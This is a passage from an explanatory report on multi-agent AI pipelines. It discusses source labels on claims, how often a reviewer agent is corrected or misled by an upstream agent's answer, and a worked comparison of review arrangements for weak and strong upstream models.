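- Income grew by 20% (calculated from pages 3 and 4).
- Next year will resemble this one (assumption).
- The total includes no one-off sales (not checked).

With the last label, the reviewer knows where to look. A program could also confirm that page 3 contains the £48 million figure, which would leave the reviewer more time for claims that no program can check.

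Researchers have tested this idea only indirectly. The grounding instruction in *The Collaboration Tax* required agents to base their claims on information they had. Removing it cut recovery from 41.4% to −2.4% on puzzles about relationships but raised it from 27.1% to 37.3% on map-like puzzles. The margins of error are too wide to be sure of either change. The restored fields in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* are closer in form to labels, but they mark what the next agent must do, not how well supported a claim is.

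The upstream agent writes the source labels, so if it is mistaken it may cite a page that does not support its claim, and it cannot label a fact it has overlooked. A citation might also make a false claim more persuasive, as naming an expert did in Brown and colleagues' notes. An experiment could test this by planting true and false claims, giving half of each a source label, and counting how often the reviewer opened the source before accepting the claim.

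### Choosing for a weak and a strong upstream agent

Suppose the investor now asks, for many companies, whether income excluding one-off sales grew by more than 10%. In one pipeline, the upstream agent is a small, cheap model that is right 60% of the time, and in the other it is a strong model that is right 92% of the time. Both pipelines use the same reviewer, which is right 80% of the time when it works alone.

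Before choosing what to show the reviewer, the designer has to run both agents separately on questions with known answers. This gives p and q, the accuracies of the upstream agent and the reviewer, and shows how often they fail together. Running the reviewer again with real handoffs gives g, how often a right upstream answer corrects it, and h, how often a wrong one misleads it. The designer has to measure these rates on their own system because they vary so much. For example, h was about 10% when Kapetanovic and colleagues used random wrong labels and 60% for the stronger reviewers in Zhang and Shrestha's pairs.

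Suppose that g is 0.6 and h is 0.4, and that the agents' errors are independent. The break-even formula gives the change in accuracy from showing the answer:

- Weak upstream agent: 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.6 − 0.40 × 0.80 × 0.4 = −5.6 points
- Strong upstream agent: 0.92 × 0.20 × 0.6 − 0.08 × 0.80 × 0.4 = +8.5 points

The table compares this with other arrangements. It assumes that an instruction to re-derive the answer lowers g to 0.5 and h to 0.2. In the last two rows, both agents answer separately and a selector settles their disagreements.

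| Arrangement | Accuracy with the weak upstream agent | Accuracy with the strong upstream agent |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream agent alone | 60.0% | 92.0% |
| Reviewer, answer hidden | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer, answer shown | 74.4% | 88.5% |
| Reviewer, answer shown, must re-derive | 79.6% | 87.9% |
| Separate answers, selector right in 65% of disagreements | 76.6% | 89.7% |
| Separate answers, selector right in 85% of disagreements | 85.4% | 94.7% |

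The designer should hide the weak upstream agent's answer. Without a good selector, that agent adds nothing and the designer can remove it. Re-derivation prevents most of the harm but doesn't produce a gain.

With the strong upstream agent, showing the answer is much better than hiding it, but the reviewer still lowers accuracy from 92.0% to 88.5%. To avoid lowering accuracy with h at 0.4, the reviewer would have to accept at least 79% of the right answers that contradict its own wrong ones, instead of 60%. The best choice is to use the upstream answer unchanged, unless the designer can improve the reviewer that much or has a selector that is right in more than 74% of disagreements. The selector could be a person who sees only the cases where the agents disagree, about a quarter of the total.

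The ranking could change if the agents often fail together, which would leave fewer disagreements to settle, or if a false "yes" costs the investor more than a false "no". The strong pipeline also needs a larger trial. To estimate h, the designer needs cases where the upstream agent is wrong and the reviewer would be right on its own. A trial of 300 questions would produce about 96 such cases with the weak agent but only 19 with the strong one, which would need about 1,500 questions to reach 96. Planting errors in the handoff would be quicker, but models accept plausible errors more readily than odd ones, so the estimate of h will be realistic only if the planted errors resemble the upstream agent's real mistakes.
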